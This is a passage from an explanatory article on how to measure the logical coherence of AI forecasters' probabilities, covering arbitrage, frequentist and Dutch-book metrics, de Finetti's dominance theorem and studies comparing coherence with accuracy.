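Raising p increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal. Solving for p and substituting it back gives

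arbitrage profit = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the square roots are 0.447 and 0.548, and the profit is about 0.010. The bettor earns this profit by moving the event's price to about 0.45, between the 0.50 the forecaster stated and the 0.40 implied by its other answer. Paleka and colleagues use 0.01 as their threshold for calling a set of answers inconsistent.

If a = 0.89 and b = 0.01, the answers' sum again misses 1 by 0.10, but the profit is about 0.057, more than five times as much. If the event is a bank surviving the year, the first answer implies an 11% chance of failure and the second a 1% chance. That difference matters much more to a depositor than the difference between a 50% and a 40% chance, and the logarithm gives it more weight. The logarithm also allows extreme answers to dominate an average. For example, a forecaster who gives 100% to both an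 event and its opposite offers an infinite profit.

Small differences near 50% produce very little profit. Answers of 0.50 and 0.51 give a profit of about 0.0001, a hundredth of the profit from answers of 0.50 and 0.60, even though the gap between them is a tenth as large. Forecasts that differ by only a percentage point or two therefore don't fail.

### The frequentist metric

Paleka and colleagues also used a measure based on statistical testing. Imagine a forecaster with a coherent model of the world that estimates each probability by running 400 simulations and counting how often the event happens. Its answers won't satisfy the rules exactly, because each count includes some luck. The frequentist metric compares a violation with the amount of luck one would expect. For negation it is

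|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when the forecaster is certain. Paleka and colleagues count a score above 0.129 as a violation, since the imaginary forecaster would exceed that only about 1% of the time. Answers of 0.50 and 0.60 score 0.143, and answers of 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.303.

The two metrics can disagree about whether a forecaster has improved. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used both to compare Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with a version trained for forecasting. On the Or check, training reduced the average arbitrage profit from 0.022 to 0.019 but raised the frequentist score from 0.094 to 0.120. The arbitrage metric grows roughly with the square of a small violation, so a few large violations can account for most of it. Training may have removed some of those while adding many smaller ones. Both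 metrics improved on the And check and got worse on negation, so averaging across the checks would have hidden these differences.

### The largest profit from a whole set of forecasts

The ten checks can miss an inconsistency between questions that don't fit any of their patterns. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the three candidates in an election a 40% chance. The probabilities add up to 120%, but if the evaluator has asked only those three questions, none of the ten checks applies.

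Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes testing all the forecasts together. The evaluator lists every possible combination of outcomes and searches for the bets with the largest guaranteed profit. To keep the profit finite, the stakes on all the bets, for or against, may add up to at most 1. Written out, the measure is

L = the maximum over stakes b₁, …, bₙ, with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1, of the lowest value, over all possible outcomes, of Σ bᵢ(Eᵢ − pᵢ)

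Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and Eᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A negative stake is a bet against the event. This is a linear program, an optimization problem that standard software solves exactly. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, L is zero exactly when the forecasts are coherent, so if L is zero, no other logical test of the same forecasts can find a fault.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied the measure to forecasts of stock prices. They showed models a stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled by how much the returns usually vary, and divided the next day's return into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked the models about each event in a separate session.

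In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. If a ticket on each range pays $1 and is priced at the model's probability, a bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sell a third of a ticket on the wide one. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor wins a third of a dollar on one narrow range and pays it out on the wide one. If it falls outside, no ticket pays. In both cases the bettor keeps the difference in price, $0.0334 / 3, or about $0.0111.

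This number is also the distance to the nearest coherent forecast. Raising the forecasts for both narrow ranges by 0.0111 (about 1.1 percentage points) and lowering the forecast for the wide one by the same amount makes them agree, and no other repair has a smaller maximum change. Dragonevskiy (2026) notes in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that statisticians established the equivalence between the score and this distance long before anyone applied it to language models.

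The stake limit makes this measure behave differently from the other two, as the negation examples show.

| Event and opposite | Gap from 1 | Arbitrage metric | Frequentist metric | Dutch-book profit with capped stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.143 | 0.050 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.303 | 0.050 |

The capped profit treats equal gaps equally, which makes it easy to interpret but insensitive to contradictions about rare events.

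Testing all the questions together can also require a lot of computation. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no questions have over a billion possible combinations of outcomes. Dragonevskiy notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set of questions, whereas checks on two or three questions at a time stay fast. This isn't a problem for the 14 stock events, because there are only four possible outcomes.

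Among the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding can't explain even the lowest figure, because the models gave four decimal places, and rounding at that precision could produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

The researchers also asked about returns on a single day two, five and ten years ahead. Nobody can score those forecasts for accuracy until then. The average profits were between 0.007 and 0.008, about three and a half to four times the next-day figure for GPT-OSS-120B.

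### How the score depends on the prompt

Andrews and Sarkar asked each question separately because different users send questions to a model in separate sessions. They then changed one thing at a time, using GPT-OSS-120B.

| Change to the prompt or procedure | Average Dutch-book profit |
|---|---|
| Add a count of how often past returns fell in each range | lower |
| Tell the model to count past returns itself and adjust from there | much higher |
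| Name the company | somewhat higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | much higher |
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | lower |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | close to zero |
| Average five answers to each question | slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant remark | usually higher, by up to about ten times |

The remarks were ones a user might make casually. In one, the user mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%. In another, the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The gut feeling and a remark about feeling optimistic reduced coherence the most. A plausible explanation is that every answer moves towards a number like 70% when the user mentions it. If this raises both the probability that a return falls in some range and the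 probability that it doesn't, their sum will exceed 1. The remark about optimism accompanied every question, so even if it might count as weak evidence that the stock will rise, the answers should have shifted together and remained coherent.

Averaging helped little because there was hardly any variation to remove. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases. Similarly, when Fluri and colleagues asked older models the identical question four times, random variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations seen with reworded questions. Most of the incoherence in both studies therefore seems to be a stable response to how a question is worded or which event it names, which averaging can't remove.

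Asking about all 14 events at once reduced the profit to roughly the level that rounding would produce. So GPT-OSS-120B can give coherent probabilities when given the whole set, but a good score on grouped questions is weak evidence that users who ask separately will get coherent answers. An evaluator should probably ask questions the way users will.

A model's consistency can also depend on the form of the question. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested a model called Jev, which can answer yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. When asked a separate yes-or-no question about each of three outcomes, exactly one of which had to be true, Jev gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average. In a single multiple-choice question, the probabilities are forced to add up to 1. But the probability of the same answer differed by 0.09 on average between the two forms, so a perfect consistency score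 on multiple choice doesn't mean that the model gives the same probabilities when the question is asked another way.

Prompting a model to pass one check may not help with others. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, while strong violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

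The score also depends on how many events the evaluator includes and which ones. Adding an event can raise the largest guaranteed profit but can't lower it, because the bettor can ignore the new event. The choice of events matters even when their number is fixed. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions about two days of returns. In some sets, the questions about both days together added up exactly to one of the questions about a single day. The average profit was 0.0021 higher for these sets than for sets in which the questions were spread out so that they didn't add up this way. That difference is about as large as GPT-OSS-120B's entire score in the main experiment.

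Two consistency scores are therefore comparable only if the forecasters answered the same questions under the same prompt. Even then, the ranking may not hold under other prompts. Andrews and Sarkar ran their prompting experiments on only one model, so their results don't show whether the most coherent of the 15 would still rank first if every user mentioned a phone battery.

### Points moved by a reviewing model

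Suppose a forecaster gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. Austria is one such country and 7% is less than 8%, so the forecasts are coherent and no bettor can guarantee a profit. But they imply that if Russia invades any such country, there is an absurdly high 87.5% chance that it invades Austria.

The example comes from *The best forecasters agree with themselves* by FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts. FutureSearch argues that the best current agents rarely fail plain logical checks, so evaluators need a test that detects implausible combinations as well as impossible ones. GPT-5.1's results suggest that models in general fail these checks more often than that, but FutureSearch tested newer models.

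FutureSearch has a language model review an agent's forecasts and change those that don't fit together. FutureSearch's *World Modeling* explains that the reviewer looks for shared drivers, which are assumptions that several forecasts depend on. For example, a forecast of OpenAI's revenue and a forecast of when it will go public should follow from the same view of the company's growth. FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* traces the idea to 1966, when Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation filled in grids by hand to show how each future event would change the probability of the others.

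The consistency score is the average number of percentage points by which the reviewer changes each forecast. FutureSearch suggests that a sensible correction to the Russia forecasts would raise the first a little and lower the second a lot. If the reviewer raised the first from 8% to 9% and lowered the second from 7% to 0.5%, the changes would be 1 point and 6.5 points, for a score of 3.75.

FutureSearch measured nine agents on BTF-3, its set of resolved questions, which agents answer using a frozen copy of the web from before the outcomes. The reviewer goes through the forecasts in date order so that it never uses a later question to correct an earlier one. It changed forecasts by an average of 0.96 points per question for an agent built on Claude Opus 5, the lowest figure, and 2.04 for one built on Claude Sonnet 5, the highest. These averages are small partly because most of the questions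 have no related ones, and the reviewer doesn't change the forecasts for those. The same agent would probably score worse on a set with more related questions.

This measure requires more than logic, because the reviewer needs enough knowledge of geography and politics to recognize that an invasion of Austria is unlikely. That knowledge lets the measure catch errors that the others miss, but it also makes the score depend on the reviewer's judgment. An agent that had found good evidence for a surprising connection between two events could lose points if the reviewer lacked that evidence. An agent built on the same model as the reviewer might need fewer changes because the two tend to make the same judgments. If the reviewer's training data included events after the forecast dates, its corrections could draw on the outcomes, so the score would partly measure accuracy.

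The reviewer can also make mistakes. In eight revisions, it reached one number but recorded another, usually only its first digit, and FutureSearch corrected these afterwards. A linear program avoids such errors and always gives the same result for the same forecasts, but it would give the Austria forecasts a perfect score.

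## Does inconsistency always cost accuracy?

In one sense, inconsistency always reduces accuracy, because for every incoherent set of forecasts there is a coherent set that would have scored better whatever happened. But an incoherent forecaster can still be far more accurate than a coherent one, because coherence requires no knowledge of the world.

### A better score whatever happens

The previous section relied on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which states that a Dutch book exists against a set of forecasts if and only if the forecasts are incoherent. One direction is easy to prove. If the forecasts all come from one probability distribution, every ticket costs exactly what it pays on average under that distribution, so any combination of bets has an average profit of zero and can't make money in every case. It is harder to prove the other direction, that some combination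 of bets is certain to win whenever no single distribution fits the forecasts.

De Finetti also proved a version about scores. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to each of two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Whichever it is, the squared errors add up to

(0.6 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52

If the forecaster had given 0.5 to each, the penalties would have added up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The forecaster could have lowered the total penalty by 0.02 without knowing anything about the event. Statisticians say that the second pair of forecasts dominates the first.

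The same thing happens when the forecasts add up to less than 1. In an example from *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce, 1998), someone who gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 pays a penalty of 10 cents if the first happens and 50 cents if the second does. Giving 0.7 and 0.3 would have saved a cent either way.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set dominates it. The proof covers every continuous, strictly proper score, as long as the total is the sum of the scores on the individual questions. They also proved that nothing dominates a coherent set, so improving one requires information about the world. Later work extended the theorem to scores that don't add up across questions, and Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for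 Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, found the weakest condition that can replace continuity.

The theorem requires a strictly proper score. Absolute distance between forecast and outcome is an improper score. Under it, two forecasts of 0.6 receive a total penalty of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and two forecasts of 0.5 also receive 1, so coherence doesn't reduce the penalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a related objection by Ben Levinstein, who showed that the argument can fail if the importance of a question depends on what happens. In an extreme case, an evaluator asks about each outcome separately but scores only the forecast for the one that happened. Under squared error, two forecasts of 0.6 would then receive a penalty of 0.16 and two forecasts of 0.5 a penalty of 0.25, so the incoherent pair would do better,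 and the best strategy would be to give every outcome 100%.

### The nearest coherent forecast

The guaranteed reduction in error can be explained geometrically. The two forecasts are the coordinates of a point in a square, with the first on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. The two possible outcomes are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts are the points on the line between them, where the coordinates add up to 1. The summed squared error is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for the actual outcome.

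The nearest point to (0.6, 0.6) on the line is (0.5, 0.5). The shortest path from a point to a line meets it at a right angle, so Pythagoras' theorem applies. The squared distance from the forecast to either corner, 0.52, is the squared distance to the line, 0.02, plus the squared distance from there to the corner, 0.50. Moving to the line removes the 0.02 whichever corner is correct. In general, if the sum of the two forecasts differs from 1 by s, moving to the nearest coherent pair changes each forecast by s/2 and reduces the squared distance to either corner by s²/2.

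With more questions, the coherent forecasts fill a solid shape whose corners are the possible outcomes. This shape is convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. At the coherent point nearest the forecast, the direction back to the forecast and the direction to any corner must be at least 90 degrees apart. If the angle were smaller, a short step towards that corner would stay inside the shape and end up closer to the forecast, so the starting point would not be the nearest. Because the angle is at least 90 degrees, the saving equals or exceeds the squared distance moved.

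For example, one forecaster in the previous section's table gives a 30% chance of heavy rain on Saturday and a 20% chance of any rain. The nearest coherent forecasts are 25% for both. If Saturday is dry or it rains heavily, changing to these forecasts reduces the total squared error by 0.005, which equals the squared distance between the old and new forecasts. If it rains lightly, the reduction is 0.105.

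Other proper scores have their own measures of distance, so the nearest coherent forecast depends on the score. For the logarithmic score, the guaranteed improvement is the arbitrage profit described in the previous section. For the forecaster who gives a bank an 89% chance of surviving the year and a 1% chance of failing, the nearest coherent pair is 94% and 6% under squared error, but about 96.6% and 3.4% under the logarithmic score. If the bank fails, the logarithmic score's pair has a worse squared error than the original forecasts (1.87 against 1.77).

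The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as an objection to the whole argument, since the theorem does not guarantee that any single repair improves the forecasts under every reasonable score. In this example, 94% and 6% beat the original forecasts under both scores. The same is true for any forecasts of an event and its opposite if the evaluator changes both by half the gap.

### Coherent but wrong, incoherent but close

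The theorem compares a set of forecasts only with its own repaired version, so it doesn't show which of two forecasters will be more accurate. The table shows the summed squared error of five pairs of forecasts for two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen.

| Forecasts | Coherent? | Cost if the first happens | Cost if the second happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | no | 0.10 | 1.30 |
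| 0.8 and 0.2 | yes | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | yes | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | yes | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | yes | 0.72 | 0.32 |

If the first outcome happens, the incoherent forecaster in the top row does far better than the coherent one in the bottom row. A coherent forecaster who gave the first outcome a probability of 0 and the second a probability of 1 would get the worst possible penalty, 2.

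The table also shows that becoming coherent doesn't guarantee an improvement. A forecaster who starts with 0.9 and 0.3 does worse by lowering 0.9 to 0.7 if the first outcome happens, and by lowering 0.3 to 0.1 if it doesn't. Among coherent pairs, only those that give the first outcome a probability between about 0.776 and 0.806 do better than the original in both cases.

Even the best repair can make an individual forecast worse. If the first outcome happens, changing the forecasts from 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.2 lowers the total squared error from 0.10 to 0.08, but raises the first forecast's error from 0.01 to 0.04. Benchmarks usually include a question about an event but not one about its opposite, so a developer who uses extra questions to repair a model's forecasts can't be sure of a better score if the benchmark counts only the original questions.

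The guaranteed improvement is also small unless the forecasts contradict each other badly. If the probabilities of an event and its opposite miss summing to 1 by 0.10, correcting them improves the Brier score by only 0.0025 per question. In the test by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.1's gaps had a root mean square of about 0.22, so replacing its forecasts with the nearest coherent pairs would have improved its average Brier score on those questions by 0.22²/4, or about 0.012. That is a useful amount, but most of a typical forecaster's error comes from not knowing what will happen, and making the forecasts consistent can't fix that.

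### What a disagreement proves

Suppose a model gives two different answers, p and p′, to the same question, and the correct probability given the evidence is q. Going from p to p′ by way of q can't be shorter than going directly, so

|p − q| + |p′ − q| ≥ |p − p′|

If the answers differ by d, their average error is therefore at least d/2. For example, a model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to both an event and its opposite has in effect given the event both 0.6 and 0.4, so its average error is at least 0.1. An evaluator can calculate this minimum without knowing q.

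The value of d sets no corresponding upper limit on error. A model that answers 0.9 both times when the correct probability is 0.1 has d = 0 but an error of 0.8.

Evaluators can rarely check how much error lies above this minimum, because nobody knows the correct probability for a real event. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, avoided the problem by inventing cases small enough to calculate exactly. In one case, they described an imaginary population of four groups and a piece of evidence that was more likely in some groups than in others. The correct probability that a randomly chosen member belonged to either of two particular groups was 220/317, or about 0.694. The model Jev answered 0.84 to a yes-or-no question and 0.97 to a two-option multiple-choice question.

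The two answers differ by 0.13, so the minimum average error is 0.065. The actual average error was 0.211, and the remaining 0.146 is the distance from the correct probability to the nearer answer. The average error always equals d/2 plus any distance by which the correct probability falls outside the range between the two answers. Across the four systems that Chen and Li tested, disagreement accounted for between 11% and 52% of the average error.

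For squared error, the division is the earlier one between noise and squared bias:

average squared error = d²/4 + (m − q)²

where m is the midpoint of the two answers. Replacing both answers with m removes the first term, which is another case of moving to the nearest coherent forecast.

But a better expected Brier score doesn't guarantee a better decision. Suppose a user loses 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for declining to answer, so that answering is worthwhile only with at least 90% confidence. A user who relies on Jev's 0.84 forecast declines and loses 0.10. A user who relies on the 0.97 forecast answers yes and has an expected loss of 0.306. The two forecasts average 0.905, which is just high enough to answer yes. Compared with picking one of the two at random, averaging improves the expected Brier score by 0.004 but raises the expected loss from 0.203 to 0.306. But over all 1,000 of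 Chen and Li's cases, averaging reduced Jev's expected loss on this decision by about 0.035 compared with picking at random.

### Is coherence worth having for its own sake?

Philosophers long defended coherence with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that someone with incoherent beliefs would accept despite a guaranteed loss. Critics replied that losing money has nothing to do with whether someone's beliefs are true. Joyce argued instead that degrees of belief should be as close to the truth as possible, and set out conditions that any reasonable measure of closeness must meet. Given those conditions, Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of beliefs, some coherent set is closer to the truth in every possible world.

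Maher objected in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of Joyce's conditions are implausible and that his argument fails without them. The objection matters less for forecasting, because the theorem of Predd and colleagues relies on the score being strictly proper, and an evaluator who wants honest forecasts already has a reason to choose such a score.

On these arguments, coherence is valuable because accuracy is valuable. Williams, in *Accuracy, Logic and Degree of Belief*, presents this as an advantage, since nobody then has to accept the authority of logic as a brute fact. But some researchers go further and treat coherence as the test of good judgment. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) argue against them in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*. They criticize, among others, a 1999 book that dismisses judging decisions by their consequences as "an erroneous view". The book has a point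 about single decisions, which can turn out badly through bad luck, but luck can't explain a coherent forecaster's terrible record over hundreds of questions.

Arkes and colleagues looked for evidence that incoherence harms people. They found 107 articles on the idea that people with circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) will keep paying to swap one option for the next. None documented anyone being continually exploited this way. Among 1,036 articles on a related inconsistency, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected, only four tested whether it harmed them. In one of the four, the rate of this inconsistency fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds in which someone profited from it. The researchers also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 specialists for examples of harm and received ten studies, only one of which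 they thought worth a closer look. They acknowledge that a lack of evidence of harm isn't evidence that there is none.

The Dutch-book argument is open to reasonable challenge in everyday life, since few of us meet a bettor who knows all our probabilities. That challenge doesn't apply to a forecaster graded with a proper score. If the evaluator scores both questions of a contradictory pair, the contradiction automatically worsens the forecaster's score, so no separate evidence of harm is needed.

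Their example about HIV is more persuasive. Someone who gives a 99% chance that HIV does not cause AIDS and a 1% chance that it does is coherent. Similar beliefs in the South African government delayed treatment and led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who gives a 99.9% chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1% chance that it does not is incoherent, but would have supported treatment. The summed squared error is 1.96 for the coherent beliefs and about 0.0001 for the incoherent ones. Making the incoherent beliefs coherent would reduce their error by only 0.00004.

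Arkes and colleagues knew of only one study that compared the consistency and accuracy of people's beliefs about an important decision, *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians* (Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer, 2016). Berg and colleagues surveyed 125 academics, almost all economists, about the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. They asked how common the cancer is, how often the test makes each kind of mistake, and how likely a man with a given result is to have cancer. They then checked whether each person's answers satisfied Bayes' rule and how closely those answers matched the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

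This result compares different people, so it doesn't contradict the dominance theorem. An economist who reasons perfectly from a badly wrong figure for how common the cancer is will be consistent and wrong. The sample of 125 people is too small to rule out a weak correlation, of up to about 0.18 in either direction, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that a coherent person is well informed.

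Some of Arkes and colleagues' other arguments don't apply to forecasts. In one of their examples, adapted from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite dinner guest takes nothing when only one apple is left, but takes an apple when there are two. Adding an apple seems to reverse his preference, which breaks a standard rule of consistent choice. The inconsistency disappears once we know he is avoiding the last apple. But if a forecaster gives an event two different probabilities on the same evidence, at least one is wrong, whatever its goals are.

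They also argue that nobody could check all their beliefs for consistency. Someone with 3,000 beliefs would have 4,498,500 pairs to compare. At one second per pair, this would take about 156 eight-hour days. That is less than the six years or more they state, but still far too long for a person. A computer can make that many simple comparisons in seconds. The argument still partly applies to AI forecasters, because nobody can list every question users might ask.

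*The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* makes a better argument against pursuing coherence. It accepts that moving an incoherent set of beliefs to the nearest coherent set always improves accuracy, but argues that methods that produce coherent beliefs from the start are often less accurate. For example, a simple rule for judging which of two cities is larger is to compare them on the most reliable clue, such as whether each has an airport, and move to the next clue only if they tie. This never produces a circular ranking. A more careful rule keeps going until one city is ahead by two clues, so a single misleading clue can't decide the answer, but it can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. The paper gives plausible reasons to expect the careful rule to be more accurate, but doesn't measure whether it is.

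AI forecasters may face a similar tradeoff. An agent that researches every question separately will probably find more relevant information than one that answers them all from a single search, but its forecasts are also more likely to conflict. Its developer can keep the separate research and move the finished forecasts to the nearest coherent set, which improves the total score on those questions. Moving them part of the way also helps. If the agent gives a probability of 0.6 both to an event and to its not happening, moving both forecasts to 0.55 cuts their total squared error from 0.52 to 0.505. Training or prompting the agent to be coherent from the start doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the agent may become coherent by using less information.

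## Do more consistent AI forecasters turn out to be more accurate?

Among the AI forecasters researchers have compared, the more consistent ones have usually been more accurate. Three studies found correlations of 0.49 to 0.91 between overall consistency and accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But each study compared only a handful of systems, and making a forecaster more consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate.

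### Ten checks and two sets of questions

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They gave most of the resulting forecasters 500 sets of related questions for each of ten consistency checks. They also calculated each forecaster's Brier score on two collections of resolved questions, 242 from forecasting sites and 1,000 written from news articles.

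The table shows how strongly violations of each check correlated with Brier scores. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means the more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

| Check | Arbitrage metric, sites | Arbitrage metric, news | Frequentist metric, sites | Frequentist metric, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
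| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |

Under the arbitrage metric, Cond, which tests conditional probabilities, had a correlation with accuracy of 0.92 on the site questions, the highest of any check, and 0.71 on the news questions, just behind CondCond. The simplest check, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, was much less reliable. Its correlation was 0.60 on the site questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that contradicted themselves more were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

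Some of this variation is probably luck. With about 16 forecasters, a correlation below roughly 0.5 could easily arise by chance. Under the arbitrage metric, only And, Cond and CondCond exceed 0.5 on both collections. The 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations for individual checks, so it probably overstates the relationship, and the 0.71 from the second collection is a better guide.

There may also be a real reason why the conditional checks did best. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence checks. It passes seven of the ten checks in total, failing only Cond (because 50% times 50% is 25%), CondCond and But. Under the arbitrage metric, those three had the highest correlations on the news questions. A forecaster that answers close to 50% when it has little information will be inaccurate without failing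 the easier checks, which might explain why those checks are such weak indicators of accuracy. This explanation is incomplete, though, because But had a correlation of only 0.20 on the site questions.

Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time, because a few terrible forecasters could have produced a correlation on their own. They also cite a 2023 study by Raj and colleagues that, unlike theirs, found little or no correlation between how consistently models answered reworded questions and how accurate they were on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. That isn't surprising, since a model that has learned a misconception can repeat it however the question is worded.

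### Big differences in coherence, small ones in accuracy

The correlation was stronger in newer models. Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models on their stock-return questions and found a rank correlation of 0.914 between coherence and accuracy. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models, not their scores. Coherence varied far more than accuracy. The average Dutch-book profit was almost 100 times as high for the least coherent model as for the most coherent, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

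Coherence also separated the models much more clearly than Brier scores did. Of the 105 possible pairs among the 15 models, 101 had a statistically significant difference in coherence, while only 32 had one in Brier score.

Accuracy on these questions has limited significance because nobody can predict a stock's next-day return very well. If the scaled returns followed a normal curve, a forecaster who knew only that curve would expect a Brier score of about 0.205 on the 14 events. The models' scores fall on either side of this figure, so the models probably differ in how well they describe a typical day's returns, rather than in how well they find and weigh evidence about a particular stock. The 0.914 is therefore less useful than its size suggests to a developer who wants to know which model is best at forecasting elections or wars.

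Part of the correlation is also automatic, because Andrews and Sarkar calculated coherence and accuracy from the same 14 forecasts, and contradictory forecasts always receive a worse total score than some coherent alternative. For Mistral Small 3.2, whose average profit was 0.199, incoherence alone must have added at least 0.003 to the Brier score (0.199² / 14), and possibly much more. The range of Brier scores was only 0.019.

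Andrews and Sarkar also warn that some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, because their training data extends past the end of 2025, when the sample period ended. A model that had memorized every outcome would be perfectly accurate and coherent, which would inflate the correlation. But its Brier score would be close to zero, and no model scored anywhere near that.

FutureSearch found a similar relationship on questions about world events. It sells AI forecasts and was testing its own measure of consistency on its own benchmark, so it had an interest in the result. It gave nine agents 1,430 yes-or-no questions and compared their Brier scores with how many percentage points its reviewing model changed their forecasts. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.85. The reviewer's changes separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for Brier scores.

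Both measures rank the agent built on Claude Opus 5 first and the one built on Claude Sonnet 5 last, and these two agents account for much of the correlation. Among the other seven, the rank correlation is about 0.68, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong, in either direction, more than 10% of the time. Opus 5's first place is also somewhat provisional, because its training data runs until May 2026 and the questions cover May and June. FutureSearch looked for signs that the model had learned the answers in training and found none.

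FutureSearch argues that the consistency and accuracy rankings shouldn't be expected to match exactly, because accuracy can't produce an exact ranking either. The four agents ranked behind Opus 5 had Brier scores within 0.004 of each other, and 1,430 questions weren't enough to tell them apart. This is a fair point, because when luck affects the accuracy ranking, even a perfect measure of skill will correlate imperfectly with it. The true correlation might therefore be stronger than 0.68 or 0.85.

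The number of pairs each measure separates is much weaker evidence. Counting the words in each model's answers would probably separate nearly all 105 of Andrews and Sarkar's pairs, since some models are reliably wordier than others, but it wouldn't show which model forecasts better. Consistency scores separate systems easily because they don't depend on how events turn out, which removes a large source of luck. At least 69 of the 105 pairs differ clearly in coherence but not in accuracy. A developer would most like to use coherence for these pairs, but nobody has shown that it picks the more accurate model in them.

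### When the right probabilities are known

Chen and Li knew the right probability in each of their 1,000 invented cases, so they could compare consistency with accuracy exactly. They tested four systems: the commercial service Jev, the small open-weight model Kev, and two versions of another small model, Qwen3.5-4B. One of the Qwen versions lacked the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

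When a system spreads its probability over three or four categories, the table's error over all categories is half the sum of the absolute differences between the system's probabilities and the correct ones. Chen and Li also asked about one event in two forms, as a yes-or-no question and as a choice between two options. The error on a single event is the average distance between these answers and the correct probability. The last two columns measure inconsistency.

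| System | Error over all categories | Error on a single event | Gap between an event and its opposite | Gap between the two question forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev | 0.235 | 0.294 | 0.506 | 0.063 |
| Jev | 0.268 | 0.186 | 0.093 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, assistant version | 0.320 | 0.378 | 0.800 | 0.113 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, base version | 0.374 | 0.257 | 0.116 | 0.214 |

Kev had the lowest error over all categories, but the sum of its probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 1 by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.09 for Jev. An evaluator who used this check to choose between the two would have picked Jev, the less accurate forecaster.

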